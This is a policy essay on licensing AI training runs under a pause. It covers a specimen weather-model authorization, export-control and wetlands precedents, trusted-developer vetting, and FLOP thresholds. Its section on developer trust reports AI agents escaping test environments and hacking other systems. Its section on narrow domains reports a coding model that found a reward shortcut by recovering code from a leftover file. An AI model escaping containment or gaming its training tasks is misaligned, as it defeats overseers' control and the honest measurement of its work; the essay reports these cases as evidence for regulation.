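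The Export Control Joint Unit's general guide, *Open general export licences (OGELs)*, lists annual reports among every user's duties, but *Using SPIRE to get an export licence*, a guide to the online licensing system, says that only certain OGELs require them. The text of the June license doesn't require them. It requires exporters to notify the government only of particularly sensitive items sent to Chile, Cyprus, Iceland, Singapore or Uruguay, which don't belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls. In January the unit's *NTE 2026/02* (2026) announced an updated list of the OGELs that require annual reports.

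When a license requires a return, the return is short. *Open licence returns*, older guidance from the British business department, asks for the destination, the type of user (such as government or commercial) and the number of shipments. Exporters have to report even if they shipped nothing. But the guidance excludes exports of "technology", which includes information in software and blueprints. An AI regulator couldn't copy that exclusion, because a trained model is itself information in a file.

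Compliance officers visit exporters to audit their use of the license, and each exporter must fill in a questionnaire beforehand. If the officers find failures, they may send a warning letter with a deadline for fixing them. An exporter that misses the deadline can lose the use of the license. The government can also suspend that use during a criminal investigation. A suspended exporter may still apply for individual licenses and use any other OGELs that officials have not suspended. Breaking the conditions is a crime with a maximum sentence of 10 years, although Squire Patton Boggs says most cases end in a financial settlement with the customs authority.

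American sanctions licenses do not require registration. On January 29, 2026, the US Treasury issued General License 46, which allows companies to buy and export Venezuelan oil. Miller & Chevalier's *Criteria for Using Venezuela General License No. 46* explains its strict conditions. The deal must involve an American entity that existed a year before the license, and nobody from Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba may take part. Anyone who ships the oil outside the United States must send the State and Energy Departments a detailed report within 10 days, and every 90 days if the shipments continue.

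The government thus learns of some users only after they have acted, and it may never learn of those who break the reporting rule. With oil, it can still pursue the money or the tanker. A regulator that learned of a training run 10 days after it ended could no longer stop it, so advance registration seems worth the small burden.

### A specimen authorization

A general authorization for weather models, based mainly on the British license, might read:

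1. This authorization covers training a new model from scratch to forecast weather or climate from physical measurements and simulations. It does not cover training on written language, computer code or biological sequences.
2. The total computation, including trial runs, must not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
3. The developer must train in a monitored data center and use only techniques on the approved list.
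4. The developer may not use this authorization if it knows, or has grounds to suspect, that anyone will use the model to develop weapons or build it into a general-purpose AI system.
5. Before its first run, the developer must register and say where it will keep its records. It may then begin without waiting for approval.
6. Before each run, it must give the data center's inspectors its registration number, the planned FLOP and a digital fingerprint of the code and data.
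7. It must keep the code, data, computing logs and finished model for four years, and let inspectors examine them.
8. Within 10 days of finishing a run, it must report the FLOP used and the results of the regulator's standard tests. Every January it must report its number of runs, even if there were none.
9. If inspectors find a breach, the developer must correct it by the date they set. The regulator may suspend this authorization for any developer at any time, including during a run. A suspended developer may apply for an individual license.
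10. This authorization expires after two years.

The fingerprint in condition 6 is a short string that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. It serves the same purpose as the reference on a customs declaration. Inspectors could record it without reading the data, then check months later that the developer had kept the data it used. A weather service with secret methods would have to show them to an inspector only if it were audited, whereas the draft agreement would require it to submit them before every run.

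For condition 2, the regulator would also need a rule for counting operations. Chips can work with numbers of different precision, and each operation takes fewer resources at lower precision. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their equivalent at a standard 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so a developer couldn't lower its total by switching number formats.

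The expiry date accounts for improvements in algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a run of 10²³ FLOP in two years will match one of 9 × 10²³ today, just under the draft agreement's threshold for a ban. In five years, a run of the same size will match one of more than 2 × 10²⁵ today. Weather models may improve more slowly than language models, but officials would have to review the evidence before renewing.

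With this authorization, the weather service could start training on the day it registered. But no official would have judged the run beforehand, so protection would depend on whether officials defined the class correctly and whether the weather service described its run truthfully. Penalties for honest mistakes would also need care, because Scher and colleagues would presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. If a weather service could face that presumption for misreading condition 1, its lawyers would probably tell it to apply for an individual license anyway, and the authorization would save little work.

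### Carve-outs in the draft agreement

The draft agreement already leaves room for classes of run. Article IV(4) allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Even a draft meant to prevent superintelligence through low limits and close inspection therefore lets officials treat some fields differently from the rest.

A usable rule has to do more than name a field. "Medical technology" could mean a program that outlines tumors on scans, but it could also mean the Dutch hospital group's language model, which might answer questions about chemistry as readily as questions about patients. The specimen authorization avoids this problem by restricting the training data as well as the purpose. Safety evaluations are harder to define this way because testers sometimes train a model further to see what dangerous abilities they can bring out.

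Scher and colleagues also suspect that their definition of AI is too broad, and suggest narrowing it to exempt obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. If image recognition later proved more dangerous than expected, officials would have to change the definition before they could act. A carve-out that required registration and records would instead let them start with the developer that worried them.

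### Wetlands and the difficulty of drawing a class

The main warning about general permits comes from wetlands regulation in the United States. Under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, landowners need a permit to put soil or rock into many rivers and wetlands. The Army Corps of Engineers may issue general permits only for activities that do little harm, individually and in total. By 2016, general permits covered 90 to 95% of the activities that property owners sought permission for.

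In *General Permits*, two environmental lawyers and a professor of business law (Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette 2016) do not dispute the theory but argue that agencies such as the Corps often abuse general permits in practice. Biber and Ruhl note that the Corps has at times used these permits for surface coal mining, which can bury streams under waste rock, and has given some developers permission after the fact. They add that, according to critics, the Corps has relied on general permits so broadly that it struggles to identify and prosecute violators. Biber and Ruhl themselves warn that political resistance to regulation may lead an agency to effectively lower its standards through general permits.

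An AI regulator would face the same pressure. Every company whose run fell just outside a class would have reason to lobby for a wider one, and a regulator with a backlog would have reason to agree. Approving a training run after the fact would be worse than approving a small pond after the fact, because someone might already have copied the model.

Defenders can reply that this is a complaint about how the Corps applied its legal test, and that lawmakers can make such a test harder to interpret loosely. They could write the size limit and the excluded data into law, so that the regulator couldn't relax them. They could also make every authorization expire. General permits under the Clean Water Act last five years at most, and an agency with doubts about one can let it lapse, whereas it must hold a public hearing to revoke a wetlands permit early. Individual review can also be subject to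 pressure. Nvidia and AMD, for example, agreed to pay for their export licenses.

The objection that good class rules are difficult to write is harder to answer. The EPA was able to issue general permits for asphalt plants and stone quarries on tribal land in 2015 because the facilities in each group were similar in size and used similar equipment. But a federal appeals court sent the EPA's 2013 general permit for ships' ballast water back to the agency. Even experienced drafters leave gaps. General License 46 excludes companies "owned or controlled" by Russians or Iranians, but Miller & Chevalier note that it doesn't make clear how large a stake counts as ownership.

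Users also need help applying a rule. According to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Notices to exporters*, the unit announced on October 12, 2026, that it was temporarily pausing its service for classifying items on the control list. Two days later, it announced an expansion of its military and dual-use OGELs. Together, these changes let more exporters act on their own judgment while reducing the official help available to them.

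A mistake in a class rule can also let through more dangerous runs than a mistake in a single review, because the rule admits every run that fits the class until someone notices the error. Publishing the rule helps outside researchers find the error, but it also helps developers who want to exploit it. A cautious regulator would therefore begin with one narrow class of closely similar runs, license all other runs individually, and read the first year's reports before widening the class.

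## The case for authorizing trusted developers

A class rule for weather models works only while officials can name the features that make a weather model safe. For general-purpose models, those features keep changing. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A California bill that the governor vetoed the same month would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but almost certainly not o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) use this example in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* to argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models.

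Ball and Ramakrishnan want to place duties on any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, though they leave open what those duties should be. They do not propose trusted-developer status. Supporters of that status can borrow most of their reasoning, but need to justify separately why it supports letting a company proceed, since Ball and Ramakrishnan use it to argue for supervision.

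### Why vet the developer

Companies change more slowly than their models do, and authorizing companies also reduces the number of runs affected by disputes over measurement. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a regulator must answer before it can measure a run. It must decide whether to count the computation that generated synthetic training data, whether to count repeated work twice when a run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, and how to treat a technique that the developer tried and abandoned. A regulator would still need answers to enforce the pause's upper limit, but a dispute over 20% of a run's computation would matter only near that limit, not at the edge of every authorized class.

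Some dangers also have nothing to do with the features of a training run. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee responsible for preventing both. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has such information. An official who reviewed either model alone might see little to worry about.

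Their comparison with banks and drugs shows when this matters. American law mostly regulates drugs one at a time, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI training is closer to banking by this test, since a partly trained model is only as secure as the laboratory that holds it. An official who approved a training run a month ago does not know whether the laboratory has since dismissed its security team.

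Authorizing trusted developers could also encourage candor about what their models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. A regulator that vets developers could instead check how hard they look, and require them to report new abilities regularly to keep their trusted status.

The strongest version of the case is that officials should examine a developer's security, testing, staff and honesty once, thoroughly, and then allow its routine runs without reviewing each one. A laboratory that carries out 300 mid-sized runs a year would face one serious examination instead of 300 hurried ones.

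### The Validated End-User program

BIS has vetted organizations this way since 2007. Its Validated End-User (VEU) program lets American suppliers ship controlled goods to approved buyers in China and India under a general authorization. A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments, and other agencies where appropriate, decides which buyers qualify.

Under BIS's regulation, the committee considers whether the buyer has kept to appropriate uses and complied with American export controls, whether it can comply with the program's rules, and what relationships it has with other companies. It also considers the buyer's government, including its support for international export controls. The buyer must agree to inspections, and officials may visit before approving it.

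According to BIS's *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, an approved buyer may receive only the items on its own published list, at the addresses on that list. It can't move them to an unlisted site, even one that it owns. Items that the United States controls to prevent missile proliferation or repression are ineligible, and buyers in China may use the rest only for civil purposes. Buyers must keep records, report significant changes in their circumstances, and often follow conditions like those on an individual license. A company that fails the vetting may still apply for licenses in the ordinary way.

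The status has no expiry date, but the government can change or revoke it at any time.

### The chip plants in China

In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the program so that a few foreign chipmakers could bring most American equipment, software and technology into their Chinese plants without licenses. On August 29, 2025, BIS announced it would end the arrangement. The formal notice, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), appeared on September 2 and took effect on December 31. It removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix from the program, along with a plant in Dalian that SK hynix had bought from Intel. The Taiwanese company TSMC said its Nanjing plant would also lose its status on December 31, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

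BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that the program put American companies at a disadvantage, because no American-owned chip plant had the same privilege. Under licensing, BIS intended to approve applications to keep plants running and refuse applications to expand or upgrade them. That distinction is reasonable for a government that wants to limit China's chip industry, but BIS could perhaps have made it without ending the program. It already lists eligible items plant by plant, so it could have cut each list down to spare parts and supplies.

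The chipmakers could reasonably think the government had withdrawn a promise. BIS's guidance says that the government will revoke the status of a company that breaks the rules or can no longer follow them, and BIS accused none of the companies of either in its notice. The Korea Times (2025) described the status as reducing the licensing burden on Samsung and SK hynix. A company that had planned its plants around the status had 120 days to get licenses, and little prospect of getting one for an upgrade. BIS took no public comments before it acted. The government had made no legally binding promise, because the guidance also allows it to revoke the status "as circumstances warrant". But a company deciding whether to build a plant probably cares more about what the government is likely to do than about what it is allowed to do.

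The notice also gives a rough measure of the work that vetting saves. BIS expected about 1,000 more license applications a year after removing three companies from the list. It estimated that submitting them would take 495 hours, or about half an hour each. That excludes the wait for an answer and the officials' time.

### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2024, BIS opened the program to data centers with *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Three months later, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips and the parameters of the most advanced models. The rule divided the new data center status into two tiers.

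Universal status was for companies based in the United States or a close ally. Each could put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside that group, and up to 25% outside the group in total. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power at home. National status was open to companies from any country that the United States did not consider a concern, if their government had reached an arrangement with Washington. These companies could each buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

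The vetting was far more demanding than for a chip plant. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required a company to have no ties to the military or intelligence services of certain countries, and to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment. The company also had to count its chips at every site twice a year, vet its staff, and have an outside assessor certify its security every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each data center needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

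The guidelines also barred a vetted company from training the most advanced models outside the United States and its close allies without BIS's permission. It could fine-tune them there if the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the operations in the original training. For a model that had taken 10²⁶ FLOP, that would allow 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 250 times the limit on post-training in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. BIS chose the figure to control where advanced models were trained, so it does not show how much fine-tuning would be safe. But the guidelines are a precedent for making permission depend on both the developer and the training run.

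The White House had described universal status as "global and enduring". On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS said that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) explains that a year later the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce acted as if it were gone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, including the category of advanced models subject to the training limits.

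The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, but it exempts sales to qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States if the supplier reports them. A company's headquarters is a much weaker reason to trust it than its security, though it is much easier to check.

BIS dropped the tiers before companies had to comply, so a regulator has a detailed design to draw on but no record of how well it works.

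### Whether developers have earned the status

The 2026 record gives a regulator reasons to doubt that developers will keep their safety commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, reports in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped theirs in the past two years. Those commitments were voluntary, so a company that revised its own policy did not break a license condition. But a vetting committee would rely heavily on internal policies, and it would have to ask whether they would still be in force a year later.

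Containment failures bear even more directly on the case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentions recent incidents in which models that developers were using internally escaped from test environments. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents escaped such environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on December 4, 2026. According to the same account, the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act can't be applied to such tests because it exempts research, The Next Web reported. A pause law would need to avoid that gap because training is also research.

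The incidents reflect poorly on both companies' security, but the companies deserve some credit for disclosing what happened, although outsiders can't tell whether they disclosed everything. Both have also delayed training a new model this year. If a regulator canceled a developer's status after every honest report, developers would soon stop reporting honestly. But if it never did, they could keep their status by disclosing problems without fixing them.

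On this evidence, no leading developer has earned permission to do any mid-sized training run it likes. That doesn't rule out a narrower authorization with inspections, and a regulator might learn more from the first round of vetting than from anything the companies have published. The external auditors that several companies have agreed to hire by December 31 could supply some of the evidence for that vetting.

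Someone would also have to set the standard. ARI (2026) reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models using unspecified criteria, which would be a poor basis for deciding whom to trust. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a hybrid system in which private bodies, under government authority, certify developers that choose to take part. A Lawfare article describes another plan under consideration inside the executive branch for a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

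Critics of that plan worry that the industry would capture the organization. The worry is greater when the organization hands out permission to train, because its largest members would benefit from lenient vetting of themselves and harsh vetting of newcomers.

### Objections to relying on trust

Ball and Ramakrishnan see it as an advantage that their $1 billion threshold would spare small companies from legal duties. A law that instead gave vetted companies permission to train would shift the advantage to large companies. BIS says companies that already have export compliance systems will find it easiest to qualify for its program, and AI developers with security departments would have a similar advantage.

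If getting and keeping trusted status cost a developer $300,000 a year, and applying for a license for one run cost $10,000, the status would pay for itself at 30 runs a year. A laboratory with 300 runs would spend $1,000 a run, while a start-up with three would spend $100,000 a run or keep applying for licenses. These figures are invented, but the fixed cost of vetting will favor the developers that train most. A regulator could charge small developers less or require less of them. Lower requirements are harder to justify, because thieves can copy a dangerous model from a small company as easily as from a large one.

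A more basic difficulty is that a careful, honest developer can still train a dangerous model. Vetting reduces the chance that a developer lies about a run or lets someone steal the result. It does much less about abilities that nobody expected. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous model, and the chances were independent, a developer with 300 runs a year would face a yearly risk of

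1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

The chances may well not be independent. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a flaw in one of a developer's models or processes can spread to others, for example when a badly behaved model helps to build its successors. This is, as they argue, a good reason to regulate the whole company. But if the vetting committee misses such a flaw, it will have authorized every run that the flaw affects.

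Supporters can answer that people reviewing individual runs can't predict abilities either. That is a fair reply when a review would only repeat checks the developer already does well, but it fails when a run uses an unfamiliar method, because a reviewer could at least require tests during training.

Withdrawing the status would be difficult in practice even where the law made it easy. A regulator that suspended a large laboratory might stop dozens of runs and receive hundreds of license applications in the same month. If only three or four companies held the status, suspending one would also give business to its rivals, and officials might hesitate for that reason alone. The opposite danger is that a government will withdraw the status from companies it has not accused of wrongdoing, as happened with the chip plants. Developers who expected this would invest less in earning the status.

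Lawmakers could reduce both risks by setting out in advance the grounds and stages for withdrawing an authorization. A developer with an overdue report might lose the right to start new runs until it filed the report. After a security failure, inspectors could halt the runs at the affected site and let those elsewhere finish under observation. If the government changed its policy for reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct, it could give several months' notice, unless the old policy had become dangerous.

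Trusted status also fits a national pause better than an international one, because rival governments would find it hard to rely on each other's judgments of developers. Beijing would have no more reason to accept an American finding about a developer than one about a training run. Under an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues, both governments would therefore probably have to vet every developer.

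### Requiring a vetted developer and a qualifying run

The objections are much weaker if trusted status is only half of what a developer needs. Ball and Ramakrishnan briefly consider a similar combination for imposing duties, which would apply only to companies that had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and also spent more than a set amount. For permission, the combination could work as follows:

| | Run fits a published class | Run fits no class |
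|---|---|---|
| Vetted developer | Starts after giving notice | Officials review the run |
| Unvetted developer | Officials check the developer | Officials review both |

The rule would need to bar vetted laboratories from carrying out training runs for unvetted customers under the laboratories' own names. Otherwise, those customers could pay a laboratory to help them avoid case-by-case licensing. BIS's program deals with this by requiring that goods go to the approved company for its own use.

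Suppose the limits are those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the only published class covers weather models up to 10²³ FLOP. A large laboratory with trusted status plans three runs. The first, a weather model at 5 × 10²² FLOP, can start once the laboratory notifies the inspectors. The second, a language model at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, uses a new training method and fits no published class. Officials therefore read the code and data and decide on tests, but they don't need to examine the laboratory's security again. The third, at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is above the threshold for the ban, so it is illegal even for a trusted developer.

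A university might want to train a weather model at 3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 64 H100s about two weeks. Vetting the whole university would be impractical because it has hundreds of research groups with different supervisors, and students come and go. Officials could instead follow BIS's practice of listing particular sites, and vet only the meteorology institute and the data center it uses. The institute could then start its run after giving notice, but the chemistry department could not use the institute's status. The University of Manchester could register once for a British export license because registration, unlike trusted status, involves no judgment of each department's conduct.

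A start-up founded eight months ago wants to forecast wind for power companies. Its model needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 36 days on 16 rented H100s, at a cost of roughly $42,000. Spending $300,000 on vetting before a run of that size would make little sense. If the start-up rents the chips in a data center that officials have already vetted, they need to check only the start-up's owners, staff and plans for the model. The start-up has no track record, but BIS's guidelines for data centers accepted a "credible plan" to meet the standards in place of a record of meeting them, and an AI regulator could do the same for a first run in a published class. After three runs without a breach, the regulator might grant the start-up trusted status for weather models only.

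The start-up would still be worse off than the laboratory if it wanted to train the language model with the new method. Officials would have to review both the company and the run, and the start-up would be paying its staff while it waited. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by reviewing the company and the run at the same time and setting one deadline for both decisions.

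## Which features of a run could define a safe class

A vetted developer can start a run on notice only if the run fits a published class, so even that scheme needs someone to describe harmless runs in advance. Officials could define a class by a run's computation, methods, field, data, or starting model, or by what the finished model can do.

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) suggests four tests for any feature that a law uses to define which models it covers. The feature should track the risk, be hard to get around, be clear enough for developers to know whether their models are covered, and stay accurate as the technology changes. Arnold and Bernardo were advising a California working group on frontier AI policy, not designing a pause. The working group had already listed another consideration, how early anyone can determine the feature. This matters more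 in a pause, because officials can't decide whether to allow a training run based on a feature they can see only afterward.

### Total FLOP

Total FLOP does best on clarity and timing, and inspectors can check a developer's figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Arnold and Bernardo also consider it hard to get around. It tracks risk fairly well among general-purpose models, because the largest are the most likely to show unexpected abilities. Arnold and Bernardo note that the link is weaker for specialized models, which officials would most like to authorize as a class.

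A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation for each question. In an example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The paper concludes that training thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look but aren't enough to regulate AI on their own. This gap in coverage may be smaller under a pause because, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out, a dangerous amount of extra computation might require a large cluster that inspectors already monitor.

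Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, weakens FLOP as a proxy more directly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that distillation helps developers fit capable models onto privately controlled hardware.

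Many large models would still be available to distill during a pause. Distillation mostly passes on abilities that the larger model already has, so the danger depends heavily on which model the developer copies. A regulator can't tell that from a FLOP count.

### How quickly a fixed limit goes out of date

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

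Several other estimates are close to that figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3–4 times a year, one of them a guess by Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6 times a year.

Newer studies tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of six a year, but its results for different families of models range from one, meaning no progress, to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. The computation required fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level, and by a factor of 60 in a subjectively weighted average.

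The best current estimate is probably a factor of ten a year. It comes from Anson Ho, who had worked on some of these studies and reviewed them for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho also tried to account for post-training. He puts 80% probability on a range from two to 50 and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", partly because developers rarely publish how much computation they use. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still found estimates that differed by a factor of ten.

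If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a limit that starts at L₀ must fall after t years to

L = L₀ / gᵗ

For a limit of 10²² FLOP and a period of two years, the results are:

| Fall in computation needed per year (g) | Limit after two years | Time for one H100 to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 72 days |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 32 days |
| 10 (best estimate) | 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 days |
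| 50 | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3 hours |

If the best estimate is right, the limit must fall by a factor of 100. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP would cost about $200 on an H100 rented at $3 an hour. The draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and 16 of them could finish the run in just over four hours.

Officials could still enforce the lower limit in monitored data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring there doesn't weaken as limits fall, because it covers each chip individually. Finding hidden chips becomes infeasible first. A very low limit would therefore bind few developers beyond those inspectors already know about.

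Leaving the limit unchanged would also be risky. At a factor of ten a year, a run of 10²² FLOP two years from now would match one of 10²⁴ today, which is the draft agreement's threshold for a ban. A run at the 10²³ limit in the specimen authorization for weather models would match it after one year. At a factor of three, that authorization's two-year term looked just short enough, but annual renewal would be safer unless weather models turn out to improve more slowly.

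A pause might slow this progress. The draft agreement would restrict research into algorithms, and part of the past gain seems to have come from using a few good methods in ever larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of progress made training perhaps 20 times more efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP, whereas an earlier study had put the overall gain at 22,000 times. From the newer paper's results, Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2.23 times a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a limit of 10²² FLOP would fall only to 2 × 10²¹ in two years. But the paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so Epoch AI's figure is an extrapolation across five powers of ten.

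*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise warns that past estimates mix the effects of better software with those of more computation. If developers could no longer scale up their runs, software might improve more slowly than those estimates suggest.

AI systems that do research could push the rate up instead. Tadepalli modeled AI research with computing power and the number of human researchers held constant, and found that progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out any slowdown from a shortage of computation for training and experiments, and a pause would make that shortage worse. A regulator can't safely assume either outcome, so it would have to measure progress during the pause and be able to act quickly on the result. Under the draft agreement, the head of the Technical Body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately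 if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Separate limits for post-training

A single FLOP limit would let most post-training through because post-training has often used very little computation. *mSFT* (2026) calculates the computation used to train OLMo 2, a family of openly published language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training took 1.64 × 10²³ FLOP for the 7-billion-parameter model, 3.90 × 10²³ for the 13-billion and 1.16 × 10²⁴ for the 32-billion. Post-training added about half a percent or less, or between 9 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. None of the three models would have needed permission for post-training under the draft agreement.

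Small amounts of post-training can matter a lot, and some developers now do far more of it. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one pre-trained model, GPT-4o, as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less total training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An official comparing the two models by total FLOP would therefore have judged GPT-5 less worrying.

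The draft agreement's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is meant to address this problem. The agreement counts all further training of models that existed before it as post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives standard formulas for estimating how much training the limit would allow. Fine-tuning follows the same 6 × N × D formula as pre-training. Reinforcement learning takes two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to learn from it, for a total of eight, or ten if a second copy of the model serves as a reference.

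Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. At eight operations per parameter, 10²² FLOP would cover about 39 billion tokens of practice. If each attempt at a task took 200,000 tokens, a developer could make almost 200,000 attempts without permission, and the higher limit would allow nearly two million. Nobody knows how many attempts would make such a model dangerous, and Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses.

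A rule also has to state which operations count. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides reinforcement learning into generating attempts, scoring them and learning from them, and shows that two runs with similar totals can divide the computation very differently. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts of equal length at each task and learns only from the best one. Generating the attempts takes 32 operations per parameter for every token in the chosen attempt, and learning takes six. A rule that counted only the learning would miss 84% of this computation, and more once scoring is included.

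### Approved methods

Under the draft agreement, runs in the band may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist. The draft's broad definition of the methods behind frontier models covers model design, the optimizer, data preparation and generation, the training algorithm and the technique for dividing work among chips. It excludes prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

Inspectors can check most of this by reading the code. The list would help a general authorization mainly by slowing the drift described above. If every run in a class used methods officials already knew, a model trained with 10²² FLOP next year should be about as capable as one trained with the same compute this year. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be evidence that someone had been doing banned research.

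But some of the largest past gains would have been hard to catch with a list of techniques. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. An inspector would have noticed that switch, but most of the remaining gains came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which requires no new technique. Officials would therefore need to approve ranges of settings as well as methods.

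Better data is an even larger gap, since Epoch AI thinks it may account for most of the progress. In 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it had trained from Kimi K2.5, the same open model it used for the previous version. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for that version. In one kind of task, the model has to rebuild a feature that a program has deleted from working software. An official could approve that method without knowing how much another 25-fold increase in tasks would improve the model.

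A list would work for one feature of the same run. Cursor introduced a way to correct the model at the exact point where an attempt went wrong, instead of only scoring the final result. If the list didn't include that technique, inspectors could have stopped the run until somebody had studied it.

### Narrow domains

Barnett suggests that a pause should permit some runs in "narrow, safe domains". The Technical Body could use the draft agreement's carve-outs for driving and medical technology to allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under its oversight, which would go further than a general authorization within the band.

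The best argument for a domain criterion is that some models have no way to express a dangerous ability. A program that outlines tumors takes in a scan and returns it with lines drawn on it. A driving model trained from scratch on camera footage returns commands to steer, brake or accelerate. Neither could output instructions for making a virus or breaking into a computer network, however much computation was used to train it. Inspectors can check a model's inputs and outputs in its code.

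A declared purpose is much weaker evidence that a run is safe. A company could build a driving model by fine-tuning a general model that reads and writes, and the result would probably keep many of the general model's other abilities. An authorization for "driving" would cover this model as well as a narrow one unless it specified the inputs, the outputs and the starting model. Safety research is even harder to authorize by purpose because some of it needs capable general models.

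Some narrow domains are also dangerous in themselves. Composer 2.5 specializes in coding, a skill people also need to attack computers and to build better AI. It ranked third among coding agents on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. During training it also found shortcuts that Cursor had not expected. In one task, it worked out the format of a leftover file and recovered some of the code it was supposed to write, which Cursor's monitoring tools caught. Barnett argues that governments should restrain models that can substantially speed up AI development, even if they couldn't cause a catastrophe directly. By that standard, coding should not be an authorized domain.

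### Types of data

Inspectors can verify conditions on data more reliably than conditions on purpose, because they can examine the files. Conditions on data work best when the data has a rigid format. For example, a weather model learns from grids of numbers for temperature, pressure and wind, so a program could check every file for anything else. Medical scans would need more careful checks, because images can contain writing.

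Text is far harder to check. The Dutch hospital group's model would train on 2.1 trillion tokens, more than any team of inspectors could read. They could examine a random sample. If a fraction f of the documents contained forbidden material, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

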